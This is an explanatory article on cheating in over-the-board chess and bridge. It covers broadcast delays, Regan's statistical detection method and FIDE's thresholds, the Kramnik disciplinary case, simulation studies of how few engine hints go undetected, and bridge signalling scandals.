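The obvious drawback of a broadcast delay is that the audience no longer sees the games live. When Saint Louis introduced the delay, a friend of Friedel's compared it to destroying a village in order to save it. Friedel answered that nearly everyone follows the games over the internet, where a viewer in Hamburg cannot tell whether the moves on the screen are 15 minutes old. One reader of his article disagreed, and reported following delayed broadcasts less after watching some where somebody in the chat already knew the result. This also matters for security, because if a game's result can leak ahead of the broadcast, a position can too.

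Years earlier, a journalist at the magazine *New in Chess* had objected that a delay makes sense only together with other measures, such as searching the players, blocking radio signals and letting nobody in or out during the round. The journalist argued that those measures would already stop advice from reaching the player, so a delay would spoil the broadcast for no reason.

The argument assumes a sealed hall, and no tournament hall is completely sealed. Friedel and Andrew Paulsen, who was organising a world championship for FIDE, once concluded that rigorous prevention would take a Faraday cage (an enclosure that blocks radio waves) in a remote place without spectators. Paulsen began negotiating with Bhutan, but the match took place in the usual way. More recently, a Freestyle Chess tournament in Paris had airport-style scanners at the entrance and signal detectors inside, but an official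 there told Firstpost that organisers can never guarantee 100% detection.

A broadcast delay helps most against the devices that scanners are worst at finding. The hardest device to find is a tiny receiver that transmits nothing, but it is useless without a helper elsewhere who knows the position. If that helper relies on the broadcast, a delay hampers him however well the player has hidden the receiver. A phone running its own chess engine works without the broadcast, but it is large and contains metal and semiconductors, so a search has a good chance of finding it.

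A helper in the audience is harder to stop. Friedel pointed out that in 2005 it took a large desktop computer to calculate deeper than a grandmaster, so an accomplice in the hall would have had to go out after every move to report it, and arbiters would have noticed. By 2022, he thought, a smartwatch could probably match the players in Saint Louis, and a spectator might need only to glance at his wrist and signal. A broadcast delay doesn't stop such a spectator, or an insider who sees the game as it happens. Poker organisers also have to deal with insiders of this kind.

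### Top events in 2025 and 2026

The "standard" delay for official broadcasts at the 2025 World Cup in Goa was 15 minutes, according to Nair (2025) in *FIDE World Cup 2025*. Smaller events may choose a shorter delay. The Japan Chess Federation's *Japan Chess Classic 2026 Live Games* (2026) announced a 5-minute delay for the top six boards in Osaka in August 2026.

FIDE's regulations for the 2026 Candidates in Cyprus required maximum protection but set no broadcast delay. They capped the organiser's contribution to fair-play costs at €10,000, for an event with a prize fund of at least €700,000. A player could leave the venue during a game only with the chief arbiter's permission and accompanied by an arbiter. A screen next to each board showed the game live to spectators about three metres away, so anyone in the hall knew the position immediately. Officials searched spectators with metal detectors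 on the way in, as ChessBase (2026) reported, and anyone who left had to wait for the next time window to return, which made it hard to take a position outside and come back quickly with the answer.

Nakamura, one of the eight players, called the worry about cheating at such events nonsense. PTI's *'Are We Mossad Agents In Iran?'* (2026) quotes him as arguing that, given the scanners, the arbiters and the cameras on everyone, "without inside help, nothing can happen". He understood the concern at smaller open tournaments that lack the equipment. He may well be right about a lone player with a hidden device, but inside help is a large exception, as the French team showed in 2010. Saxena reported that FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, replied that most players wanted tight measures. Sutovsky said the physical checks had hardly changed since the previous Candidates, and that the additional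 measures controlled and intercepted signals without requiring more searches of the players.

At the World Cup, fans and journalists could bring phones into the hall only during the first half-hour slot, and had to keep them in flight mode. After that they left all electronics at a cloakroom outside. Nine fair-play officers counted how often the players went to the toilet and drank water. Their chief, M. S. Gopakumar, a former Indian Air Force officer, had equipment he declined to describe, but he told Nair that "observation is the key". He had first noticed the cheats he caught at Indian tournaments because they sat unnaturally at the board, round after round.

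## The statistical test that chess uses to flag cheating

Kenneth Regan's software checked the players' moves at the World Cup while Gopakumar's officers watched their behavior. Regan is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, and his method is the only one that FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) list as approved. The method needs only the moves and the player's rating.

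### From moves to a score

The method has two stages, a quick screening and a much slower full test. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) describes the screening to tournament officials using coin flips. The software measures how often a player chose the engine's preferred move and how much value their other moves lost, then compares both with the average for their rating. It converts the result to a scale based on the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, where 50 is normal and the standard deviation is 5. An honest player reaches 65 about 1 time in 750 and 70 about 1 time in 30,000.

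Screening results can be ready within an hour of the last game. They help arbiters decide whom to watch and whether a complaint deserves more work, but Regan does not accept them as grounds for a verdict. His software runs the engine for a fixed time and by default counts everything from move 9 to move 60. A player who has just lost may instead go through the game at home and count every move the engine recommended at any moment, even though its recommendation often changes in the first few seconds. He may also pick out the stretch of moves that looks most suspicious.

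The full test takes hours per game because it examines each position separately. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) describes a model, fitted to thousands of in-person games, that estimates the probability that someone with the player's rating would choose each legal move. Regan compares this to rolling a 1,000-sided die with the moves painted on its sides, where more likely moves get more sides.

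Let *r* be the probability that the player picks the engine's first choice in a given position. The sum of these probabilities, Σ*r*, is the expected number of matches. Each position also adds *r*(1 − *r*) to the variance, and the square root of the total is the standard deviation. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the player beat the expectation:

z = (observed matches − Σ*r*) / √Σ*r*(1 − *r*)

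Suppose a player faces 200 positions, each with *r* = 0.55. The expected number of matches is 200 × 0.55 = 110, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 7.04. If he matches the engine 140 times, he is 30 above expectation, so z = 30/7.04 ≈ 4.26.

Real positions vary in how easy the engine's move is to find. When an opponent captures a queen and there is one way to take back, nearly everyone finds it. If the same player had faced many such positions, his average *r* might be 0.62. His expected total would then be 124, and the same 140 matches would give a z-score of only about 2.3. Regan says the most common outcome of a full test is that the positions prove more forcing than usual and a score that looked alarming at the screening stage falls, often into the normal range.

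The formula also treats the positions as independent. They are not quite independent, because a player who has understood the plan in a position may find several good moves in a row. Regan corrects for this by lowering the raw score by 10 to 15%, so the 4.26 in the example falls to between 3.6 and 3.8. The player would need 144 to 146 matches instead of 140 for a corrected score of 4.25.

### FIDE's thresholds and the burden of proof

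FIDE combines three tests into a single score. Move-Matching (MM) counts the player's moves that match the engine's first choice. The Equal-top Value test (EV) also credits moves that the engine rates as highly as its first choice. Average Scaled Difference (ASD) measures how much the player's moves lost compared with the engine's best, so a slightly inferior move counts differently from a blunder.

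If two scores are independent and deserve equal weight, one can combine them by adding them and dividing by √2. Regan gives the example of an online player who scores 3.5 for the quality of his moves and 3.5 for the way he clicks and switches windows, for a combined score of 4.95. FIDE's three tests are all based on the same moves, so they overlap heavily, and three scores of 3.5 from them would be much weaker evidence than three independent scores of 3.5.

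FIDE sets three thresholds for the combined score:

| Threshold | Where it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | Online chess, with no other evidence | Presumption of cheating |
| 5.00 | Over-the-board chess, with no other evidence | Presumption of cheating |
| 2.50 | Either, alongside other evidence | May support the case |

FIDE ordinarily has to prove its accusation to a panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard that comes from the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). FIDE takes this to mean 99% to 99.9% confidence in a chess case. If a player scores above 4.25 online or 5.00 over the board and FIDE's Fair Play Commission opens disciplinary proceedings, the burden shifts to the player to show his innocence. A score of 2.50 can only add weight to other evidence, such as a phone.

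An innocent player would find the presumption hard to rebut, particularly online, where he can't cite a search that found nothing. His best defence may be to argue that his expected performance was set too low. Ratings lag behind the real strength of young players who improve quickly, and Regan has said that his most important scientific job during the pandemic, when official ratings were frozen, was estimating how much these players had improved. In the example above, if the player's true *r* were 0.60 instead of 0.55, his raw score would fall from 4.26 to 2.89.

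FIDE treats a cheating complaint as manifestly unfounded if it is based only on an unsupported assumption that someone is playing above his rating.

These thresholds date from November 2024, and the changes of late 2025 may have altered the wording. The ethics commission still cited the 2024 regulations in a decision of July 2026, which is decent evidence that they were in force. It is weaker evidence that the thresholds were unchanged, because the commission was citing an article on jurisdiction.

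### One honest player in 100,000

A threshold of 4.25 sounds absurdly cautious to anyone who has met statistics in a psychology or medical journal, where a result two standard deviations from the expected value is often enough to publish. The reason for the caution is the number of people who play chess. Regan puts the number of player results in FIDE's prize-giving events at close to 100,000 a year. If every one of those players were honest and the scores followed the normal curve, some of them would still do astonishingly well:

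| z-score | How often honest play reaches it | Expected number in 100,000 honest performances |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1 in 44 | 2,275 |
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 621 |
| 3.00 | 1 in 741 | 135 |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,574 | 3.2 |
| 4.25 | 1 in about 94,000 | 1.07 |
| 5.00 | 1 in about 3.5 million | 0.03 |

If 100,000 performances by honest players were tested each year, about one would have a z-score above 4.25 by chance, and there is about a 66% chance of at least one such false alarm in a given year. With a threshold of 5.00, a false alarm would occur roughly once in 35 years. An official who treated 3.00 as proof would wrongly find about 135 honest players guilty every year.

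Statisticians call this the problem of multiple testing, and Regan uses the physicists' name for it, the look-elsewhere effect. Someone who points to a remarkable result also has to say how many results they could have pointed to. In 2023 Regan's screening gave a score of 75, five standard deviations above normal, to a player rated in the 1400s who had scored 4 points out of 9. If he had won the tournament, people could easily have taken the 75 as a sign of cheating.

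The table depends on honest players' scores following the normal curve far out into its tail. Regan has tested this with what he calls "Frankenstein Players", using millions of randomised trials to check whether scores are distributed as expected at each rating level. Most fraud detectors are tested far less. However, a few million trials would contain only about one score above 5.00, so they test the middle of the curve far better than the part where FIDE sets its threshold for over-the-board chess.

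### How the odds depend on the base rate

The odds that a flagged player cheated depend partly on the base rate, which is the share of players who cheat, so a frequency of one in 94,000 does not mean the odds are 94,000 to 1. Regan explains this with a medical test. If a test is 99.9% accurate and a cancer affects one person in 10,000, then testing 10,000 people will find the one patient and also produce about ten false alarms. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a one in eleven chance of having the cancer.

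Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any numbers:

odds of cheating after the test = odds before the test × (chance that a cheat crosses the threshold / chance that an honest player crosses it)

If 1% of online chess players cheat, the odds that a given player is cheating are 1 to 99 before the test. An honest player crosses the 4.25 threshold with probability 0.0000107. If every cheat crosses it, the odds that a player who crosses it is cheating are (1/99)/0.0000107, or about 950 to 1. This is where FIDE's figure of about 1,000 to 1 comes from. FIDE mentions only the "observed rate of cheating in online chess", without giving a number, but a rate of about 1% produces its figure, and Regan estimates the online rate at between 1% and 2%.

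For play in person he thinks that between one player in 10,000 and one in 5,000 cheats. With the same assumption about cheats, the odds come out as follows:

| Base rate | Odds of cheating after a score of 4.25 | Odds after a score of 5.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1,900 to 1 | 71,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 950 to 1 | 35,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 19 to 1 | 700 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 to 1 | 350 to 1 |

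If one player in 10,000 at a tournament cheats, about one in ten of the players flagged at a threshold of 4.25 would be innocent. FIDE therefore requires 5.00 for over-the-board games, where cheating is rarer than online, even though the test is the same.

Nobody knows these base rates very well. Regan calls one in 10,000 the "most commonly spoken estimate" and says it fits his experience. If only one online player in 1,000 cheated, the odds at 4.25 would be about 94 to 1, just under the confidence FIDE aims for. It is also unclear which group's base rate to use, since teenagers in an anonymous late-night pool and grandmasters with two cameras on them presumably do not cheat equally often.

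The assumption that every cheat crosses the threshold is also too generous. If only one in ten does, and honest players still cross at the same rate, the online odds that a flagged player cheated fall from 950 to 1 to about 95 to 1 at a base rate of 1%. Regan disagrees that this matters much, because a test that catches fewer cheats will generally also flag fewer honest players who play brilliantly, leaving the ratio unchanged. He would be right about a test that gave everyone a low score. But cheats can also stay under the threshold by taking help rarely, which doesn't make honest players any less likely to cross it.

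The threshold is as low as 2.50 when there is other evidence of cheating, because that evidence already raises the odds before the test. Suppose an arbiter finds a phone on a player and, from that alone, puts the odds that he used it at even. Honest play produces a score of 2.50 or higher about once in 161 times, so such a score could raise the odds to as much as 161 to 1. In Shevchenko's case, there was a phone and a confession, but the analysis was inconclusive and did not strengthen the case in this way.

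The other evidence has to be relevant, though. Regan describes a player who wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather and had a z-score of 3.29, which honest play produces about once in 2,000 times. If at most ten players a year dress like that, an innocent player with both the sweater and the score should turn up once in 200 years. But an official who keeps a mental list of ten such oddities will be wrong once in 20 years. And if the player had worn green sneakers, which are perhaps rarer than sweaters but have nothing to do with hiding a device, Regan would have given them no weight at all. (In the sweater case, a sharper version of the model and more games later pushed the score above 6.)

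### Kramnik and the winning streaks

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, has spent much of his time since 2023 publishing statistics about players he finds suspicious. Most of these statistics concern online blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game, and especially Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly event for titled players, which Kramnik called "Cheating Tuesdays". One of the players he wrote about was Hikaru Nakamura, who had long winning streaks in online blitz.

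Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024) answered the suspicions about Nakamura's streak with a Bayesian analysis. Bayes' rule is the right tool because it guards against the prosecutor's fallacy, which is to conclude that a player with an unlikely streak is very unlikely to be honest just because an honest player would be very unlikely to produce one.

An invented example shows how much the chance of a result under honest play can differ from the chance that the player was honest. A player is so much stronger than his usual opponents that he wins 90% of his games without cheating. His chance of winning the next 40 in a row this way is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If he wins all 40 and 1% of players cheat, the probability that he cheated is only about 41%, even assuming that a cheat would be certain to win every game. If one player in 10,000 cheats, the probability is below 1%.

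That calculation is still too harsh on him, because it assumes that somebody chose the 40 games in advance. People notice streaks after they have happened, and a critic can search his whole record for one. A run of at least 40 wins can start after any game that he fails to win, so in 10,000 games he should have about 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 15 of them. An enthusiastic online player could plausibly play that many blitz games.

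The model is crude, since real opponents differ and players have good and bad days. But good days and repeated games against the same weaker opponent make long streaks more common than they would be if games were independent.

FIDE's Fair Play Commission asked several experts to examine Kramnik's claims. FIDE's *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik* reports that they agreed Nakamura's streaks were fully consistent with normal human play. Smerdon, a grandmaster, applied Kramnik's own parameters to the 50 top blitz players on Chess.com and found nothing beyond normal statistical variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the Titled Tuesday games of Nakamura or of Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular teacher whom Kramnik had also singled out. The experts also objected to Kramnik's use of accuracy figures and performance ratings, which they considered unreliable as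 proof of misconduct.

Kramnik replied that they had misrepresented him. He said he looked for "overperforming streaks", not simply winning ones, so showing that long runs of wins are normal would miss the point. This objection is fair in principle, because beating much weaker opponents 40 times is less surprising than beating equals 40 times, and a good statistic should account for the difference, as Regan's does for moves. But Regan and Sonas, another of the experts, noted that Kramnik had not disclosed his data, his methods or his team's qualifications, so nobody outside the team could check whether his statistic accounted for opponents' strength, or how many players and periods the team had searched.

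### FIDE's ban and Kramnik's appeals

On 3 July 2026 FIDE's ethics commission banned Kramnik for two years from playing in FIDE competitions and from working in chess as an arbiter, organiser or coach. It suspended the second year for a three-year probation period and added twelve months of unpaid service to the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had wanted a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine.

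The three panel members agreed that Kramnik had engaged in cyberbullying and failed to act as a role model. A majority also found that he had made reckless and unjustified accusations, violated other players' dignity, and refused without good reason to answer the investigators' questions. The panel cleared him of three other charges, including one about integrity and honesty. In discussing that charge, the majority praised him for offering FIDE his help.

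FIDE stressed that the commission had not ruled on whether Kramnik's method was scientifically valid. The panel thought that the experts could not definitively refute a system they had seen only in fragments. The panel punished Kramnik for how he used the method. Most of the panel held that a person can accuse someone of cheating without saying so outright, by repeatedly putting a name next to a suspicious number and telling readers to draw their own conclusions. They also held that the general problem of online cheating, however serious, gave him no grounds to suspect a particular player. If his figures justified an inquiry, he could have sent them to FIDE in confidence. The panel pointed out that Regan and the platforms also run detection systems but don't publish named players' results.

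The chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented on five of the eight violations. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, any more than withdrawing from a tournament is, and that Kramnik had shown that other leading players shared some of his concerns. Arfa was referring to Carlsen's withdrawal, and the comparison has some merit, but Carlsen withdrew once, while Kramnik posted for about two years and continued after experts and players had objected.

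The harm to the players was serious. David Navara, a Czech grandmaster whom Kramnik had included in his statistics, told FIDE that he had panic attacks and suicidal thoughts in 2024. Naroditsky, who denied cheating, said in his last livestream that "if I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions". He died in October 2025, aged 29. According to ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026), a toxicology report attributed his death to an abnormal heartbeat caused by an accidental overdose. The Fair Play Commission mentioned the death in its report but did not suggest that Kramnik caused it.

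Kramnik rejects nearly all of this. He told the commission that he had accused nobody, that his posts were preliminary findings and requests for an investigation, and that he was not responsible for how others interpreted them. He said that he was willing to have his statistics independently reviewed but that FIDE had ignored his offers. He also said that he had been insulted and defamed. He denies any responsibility for Naroditsky's death or Navara's distress, and has called the verdict unlawful.

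Kramnik formally appealed his disqualification within a week of the decision, alleging repeated procedural violations, according to Алешин's (2026) report for the Russian broadcaster Vesti, *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*. He appealed both within FIDE and to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to the Russian news agency РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He is also suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages. Neither appeal had a publicly known result in early December.

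## What one or two hints are worth, and how few can be detected

Regan has long worried about the kind of cheat his test is least likely to catch. In his 2012 letter to ChessBase, he agreed that "one-bit" cheating was "the major prospective problem". In *Littlewoods Law* (2013), he acknowledged critics who thought that a player could cheat on a few critical moves per game and keep his numbers within the range of chance. One simulation study from 2026 measures how much a few hints are worth, and another measures how many a player can take before his moves reveal the cheating.

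### The value of the right moment

For *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Daniel Keren, a computer scientist at the University of Haifa, had the engine Stockfish play against itself at a rating of 1500, the level of a human past the beginner stage. White also had a helper, the same engine at its full strength of 3190, which could replace a limited number of White's moves with its own. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Keren averaged each result over a million games, which keeps the standard error below 0.001.

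Without help, White scored 0.515, slightly more than half because White moves first. With help, the score depended heavily on how the helper chose its moments:

| Hints allowed per game | At random moves | When the gain passes a fixed threshold | When waiting promises no more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | – |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | – |
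| 5 | 0.585 | – | – |

One hint at a random move did not help White. The score was slightly lower than with no hint, by more than chance would explain, so the two sets of games may have differed in some small way. Five hints at random moves helped White less than one hint at a good moment.

The size of the effect is easier to judge in rating points. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above the opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) on average. One hint at the best moment was worth about 140 rating points to White by that formula, and two about 255.

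To apply the fixed threshold, the helper compares several of its own moves with several that a 1500-rated engine might make in the same position. It uses its one hint if its own moves lead to an expected score at least 0.205 higher on average. With three hints, it can use the earlier ones for smaller gains, and the best thresholds were 0.133, 0.147 and 0.193.

The better method also considers the rest of the game. Suppose a hint now would add 0.20 to White's expected score. The helper should give it if it expects the best later opportunity to add 0.15, but wait if it expects 0.25. Keren estimated the value of waiting from the move number and the engine's recent evaluations, using a statistical model trained on 100,000 games.

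Timing matters so much because a 1500-rated player makes many reasonable moves and a few terrible ones. A hint that improves a reasonable move gains almost nothing, but one that prevents a terrible move can save the game, provided that White doesn't throw the advantage away later. Early hints are therefore a poor choice, and none of the timing methods ever chose one of the first five moves. When White had an expected score of 0.75, the final score averaged 0.67 if the position came at move 15 and 0.81 if it came at move 30. But a helper who waits too long may find that the game is already lost or that White makes no more big mistakes.

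The timing of hints could probably still be improved. Keren also played out what would have happened if the helper had waited until the next suitable moment to give its hint, and counted the better of the two results. That raised the average to 0.743, although some of the gain must come from having two tries.

### From engines to people

Human players are worse than engines at winning good positions. Keren compared the engine games with games on Lichess between people rated 1500 to 1520, and found that people who reached the same advantage scored about 0.08 less on average. Subtracting this from 0.71 gives a rough estimate of 0.63 for a human with one hint, compared with 0.51 without help.

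Keren calls that estimate conservative, but it may be too high. The gap between engines and people grows with the advantage. From a position with an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engines scored 0.81 and the people 0.64, a difference of 0.17. A well-timed hint is supposed to produce a large advantage like this. Grandmasters would waste less of it, but they also make fewer big mistakes for a helper to prevent, so a hint could be worth more or less to them.

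The simulated hints also always arrived, and White always played them. Regan's letter describes a less reliable signal. In the 1978 US Championship he blundered against Anatoly Lein, allowing a queen sacrifice followed by checkmate. Lein did not see it for 25 minutes, although people were running between the analysis room and the back of the hall to find out whether he had played it. He never did, and won with a different attack. An agreed code would work better than a restless audience, but a player who depends on one signal per game gets no help if he misses it.

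Regan made a similar point in a comment under his post *The Crown Game Affair* (2013). He thought a scheme limited to key moves had more drawbacks relative to its benefits, and more ways for the communication to go wrong. This may deter some people, but the few who go ahead are no easier to detect from their moves.

### Why totals miss the timing

A few hints hardly change how many of a player's moves match the engine's. If a player who matches it 55% of the time gets one hint per game, on a move he would have found 30% of the time, the hint adds an average of 0.7 matches per game. Over nine games of 40 moves, he gains 6.3 matches, but the standard deviation is √(360 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 9.4, so his z-score rises by only about 0.7. It would take roughly 500 games for his expected z-score to reach the 5.00 that FIDE requires for over-the-board chess.

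A more careful cheat could keep cheating indefinitely. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Christian Turk and Nicholas Polson of the University of Chicago prove that totals such as Regan's z-score cannot distinguish a player who did well in easy positions from one who did equally well in hard ones.

For example, a player faces two easy positions, in which he would find the engine's move with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and two hard ones, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. He should match the engine 2.4 times on average. Whether he finds only the two easy moves or only the two hard ones, he has two matches. His z-score is −0.48 in both cases, because the expected total and the standard deviation depend only on the positions. Yet the first pattern has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.30, and the second has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0024, which is 126 times smaller.

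The general proof follows the same steps. If we keep the positions of a game in order and shuffle the record of how well the player moved in each, the number of matches, the average loss per move and everything the formula takes from the positions stay the same. A statistic that depends only on these quantities is therefore the same for the original game and the shuffled one.

Regan's model contains the missing information, because it estimates a probability for every move, but he loses that information when he adds up the matches. Turk and Polson therefore suggest keeping his model as the description of honest play and changing how the test uses it.

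To exploit the blind spot fully, a cheat would have to miss enough easy moves to offset the hard ones he got from the engine. With one hint per game, he would hardly need to do this.

### Accuracy just after a hard position

Turk and Polson propose to test whether a player's accuracy rises just after positions become hard. They assume that an honest player does worse when the position is difficult, while a cheat consults the engine at such times and plays well after a short lag. If *c*ₜ is the difficulty of the position before the player's move number *t*, and *q*ₜ is the quality of that move, their main measure is, apart from small terms at either end of the game,

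A = ½ Σ *q*ₜ(*c*ₜ₋₁ − *c*ₜ₊₁).

Suppose one position has difficulty 1 and all the others 0. The quality of the move just after that position gets a weight of +½, and the quality of the move just before it gets −½. The weighted sum should average near zero in honest play, and well-timed help should raise it.

The measure gives zero weight to the move in the hard position itself, which is odd, because a real helper would presumably suggest that move. The simulated cheats improve one move later because Turk and Polson built in that lag, so the measure suits them unusually well. The full detector uses five more measures of the same kind, but they added almost nothing in the simulation.

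Honest players might also show the suspicious pattern. Someone who has just spent 20 minutes calculating a way through a crisis has often worked out the next few moves too, and will play them accurately. The simulated honest players never plan ahead like this, so real ones could raise more false alarms than the simulation suggests.

The new measure works best alongside the old totals. Turk and Polson compared detectors by the chance that each one ranks a random assisted game as more suspicious than a random honest game, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

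| Kind of help | Totals only | Timing only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little help on every move | 1.000 | 0.592 | 0.987 |
| Selective help that leaves the totals unchanged | 0.489 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

The combined detector loses very little in either case, which is a good reason to use it. But the selective cheat in this comparison is extreme. Its moves are rearranged throughout the game so that the best ones fall where they help most, which leaves a much stronger pattern than one or two hints would. Even then, the result depends on how the honest player is modelled. When Turk and Polson based that player on Carlsen's published accuracy, the timing detector scored only about 0.75 against the same sort of rearrangement.

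### Multiplying the evidence game by game

A detector that is right 75% of the time is far too weak to support an accusation after one game, so officials would have to collect evidence over many games. With an ordinary statistical test, every new look at the results would add to the multiple-testing problem by raising the overall chance of flagging an honest player.

Turk and Polson avoid this with a running test that works like a bet against the player's honesty. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money. After each game, the test estimates how often honest play would produce a game at least as unusual, then multiplies the bettor's money by more than 1 if the game was unusual and by less than 1 if it was ordinary. If the player is honest, the multipliers average no more than 1, so the bettor cannot expect to profit.

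Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 100 units. If the player is honest, the bets have no expected profit, so the average payout can't exceed the 1 unit staked, and the bettor has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100. If officials flag a player only when the bettor reaches 100 units, the chance of ever flagging an honest player is therefore at most 1%, however long he plays and however often they check.

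The table follows a simulated match in which the player had heavy help:

| Game | How often honest play looks this unusual | Multiplier | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.88 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 1.15 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 45.25 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.64 | 28.92 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 1.06 | 30.53 |
| 7 | 0.720 | 0.56 | 17.08 |
| 8 | 0.393 | 0.70 | 11.95 |
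| 9 | 0.270 | 0.81 | 9.73 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 172.64 |

Games 4 and 10 together multiplied the evidence by about 315, while the other eight games cut it almost in half. Both were apparently more unusual than any of the 800 honest games in the reference set, so they received the highest multiplier that a set of this size allows. Because of this limit, a single game can never take the evidence from 1 to 100, however unusual it is. This protects honest players who have one exceptional game, as well as players who cheat only once.

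The test raised no false alarms in 400 simulated honest matches. Turk and Polson also simulated a player with Nakamura's typical accuracy over 46 games, the length of one of the streaks that Kramnik questioned, and the test again raised no false alarms in 400 attempts. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov's *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (2024) had already estimated a 99.6% probability that Nakamura did not cheat during that streak. Turk and Polson's simulation used published averages rather than his actual games, so it indicates only that very accurate play does not necessarily trigger the test.

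A 1% lifetime risk is quite high for a federation that monitors everyone. Among 100,000 honest players, it would allow up to 1,000 false flags. To match FIDE's online threshold of one in 94,000, the bettor's money would have to reach 94,000 instead of 100 before a player is flagged. Because that money grows exponentially when a player gets heavy help, the expected time to a flag would rise only from about 15 games to about 37.

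### Five moves or fewer

Turk and Polson simulated cheats who used an engine only after the hardest positions, to find out how much help the running test could miss. Each match had 40 games of 40 moves. The test flagged all the cheats who had 20 assisted moves per game, 79% of those with 12, 15% of those with eight, and almost none of those with five or fewer. A player could therefore take 200 engine moves over a match with little chance of being flagged. Turk and Polson rightly warn officials not to treat the absence of a flag as evidence of innocence.

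All the well-timed help that Keren studied falls below that limit, so the most valuable help is also the hardest to see in the moves. One or two hints greatly changed White's results, and four raised the average score to 0.907, the equivalent of about 385 rating points. White would often receive fewer hints than the helper was allowed to give, because White did not always need them all. When the helper could give three hints, it used all three in only 44% of games.

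The player's results would reveal more. A gain of 0.19 points per game over 40 games puts the average score at least 2.4 standard deviations above expectation. With two hints per game, it is about 3.9 standard deviations above. But an honest player whose rating lags behind his strength also scores more than expected.

Some cheating might show up in a whole population even if no individual's score proves anything. David I. Levine, commenting on Regan's 2013 post, predicted that if officials announced a z-score threshold of 5, they would start to see a cluster of scores near 4.8. Such a cluster would be evidence that people were limiting their help to stay under the threshold, but would not identify them. It also would not reveal players who take one hint per game, because their scores stay much closer to normal.

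The limit of five moves could well be different for people. Keren's engines played chess, but Turk and Polson's games were only sequences of numbers representing difficulty and accuracy. One study placed the help where it would gain the most, and the other placed it in the hardest positions. Neither study tested its conclusions on real games where somebody knew which moves came from a helper.

Such games are scarce, and Turk and Polson suggest adding labelled engine help to games from public databases instead. Confessions could supply a few real examples. In the French case, where Regan was an expert witness according to ChessBase, Marzolo helped Feller heavily in one game and only lightly in another. Regan's test should have a much better chance of detecting the heavy help.

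## Bridge: barriers between partners and codes found on video

A bridge player can get hidden help without an engine or a phone. The most useful thing he could learn is which cards his partner holds, and his partner is sitting across the table. Organisers cannot stop all communication between partners, because telling each other about their cards is part of the game.

### What partners may tell each other

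Four people play bridge in two partnerships, and each player holds 13 cards. In an auction, they bid on how many tricks their side will try to win and which suit will be trumps, meaning it beats the others. The side that loses the auction defends, and one defender plays the first card, called the opening lead, after seeing only his own hand. A good guess about which suit to lead can decide the deal.

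Both bids and cards carry information in bridge. A player who bids spades usually has some, and partners may agree that leading a certain card shows a certain holding, as long as they don't hide the agreement from their opponents. Law 73 of the game's code, quoted in the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2016/A/4783 Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018), forbids partners to communicate through gestures, remarks or the manner in which they bid or play. A player may therefore send a message by choosing to play the three of hearts, but not by laying it sideways. Under the same law, using a secret prearranged method of communication is "the gravest possible offence".

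The forbidden messages can be very short: 2 bits for the suit to lead, or 1 for whether a suit contains a high card.

### Screens, barriers and a cough

At the 1965 Bermuda Bowl in Buenos Aires, the world team championship, opponents accused the British players Terence Reese and Boris Schapiro of using the number and spacing of the fingers behind their cards to signal how many hearts they held. Both denied it, and a British inquiry later cleared them.

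Organisers first used screens at the Bermuda Bowl ten years later. A bridge screen runs diagonally across the table, so that each player can see one opponent but not his partner. The players bid silently, which prevents them from signalling by tone of voice. They take printed cards from a bidding box and lay them on a tray, which slides through a gap under the screen. Because the tray brings two players' bids at once, the people on the far side can't easily tell which of the two was slow. After the opening lead, a small door in the screen opens far enough to show the cards on the table but not the partner's face.

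The screens did not reach the floor, and at that same tournament two Italian players were accused of signalling with their feet. Organisers responded by putting barriers under the table (Colapinto and Prince, 2016, *Some Very Dirty Tricks*). Bob Hamman, a veteran American champion, told Colapinto and Prince that screens limit the channels for signalling but cannot stop a determined adversary.

Screens also took time to spread. According to *The History of Cheating in Bridge (Part 3)*, not all American national championships had them when Sion and Cokin used the position of a scoring pencil to signal which suit to lead. Monitors, including the mathematician and professional player Kit Woolsey, broke the code by watching the pair. The American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) barred both men for five years and banned them from playing together for life.

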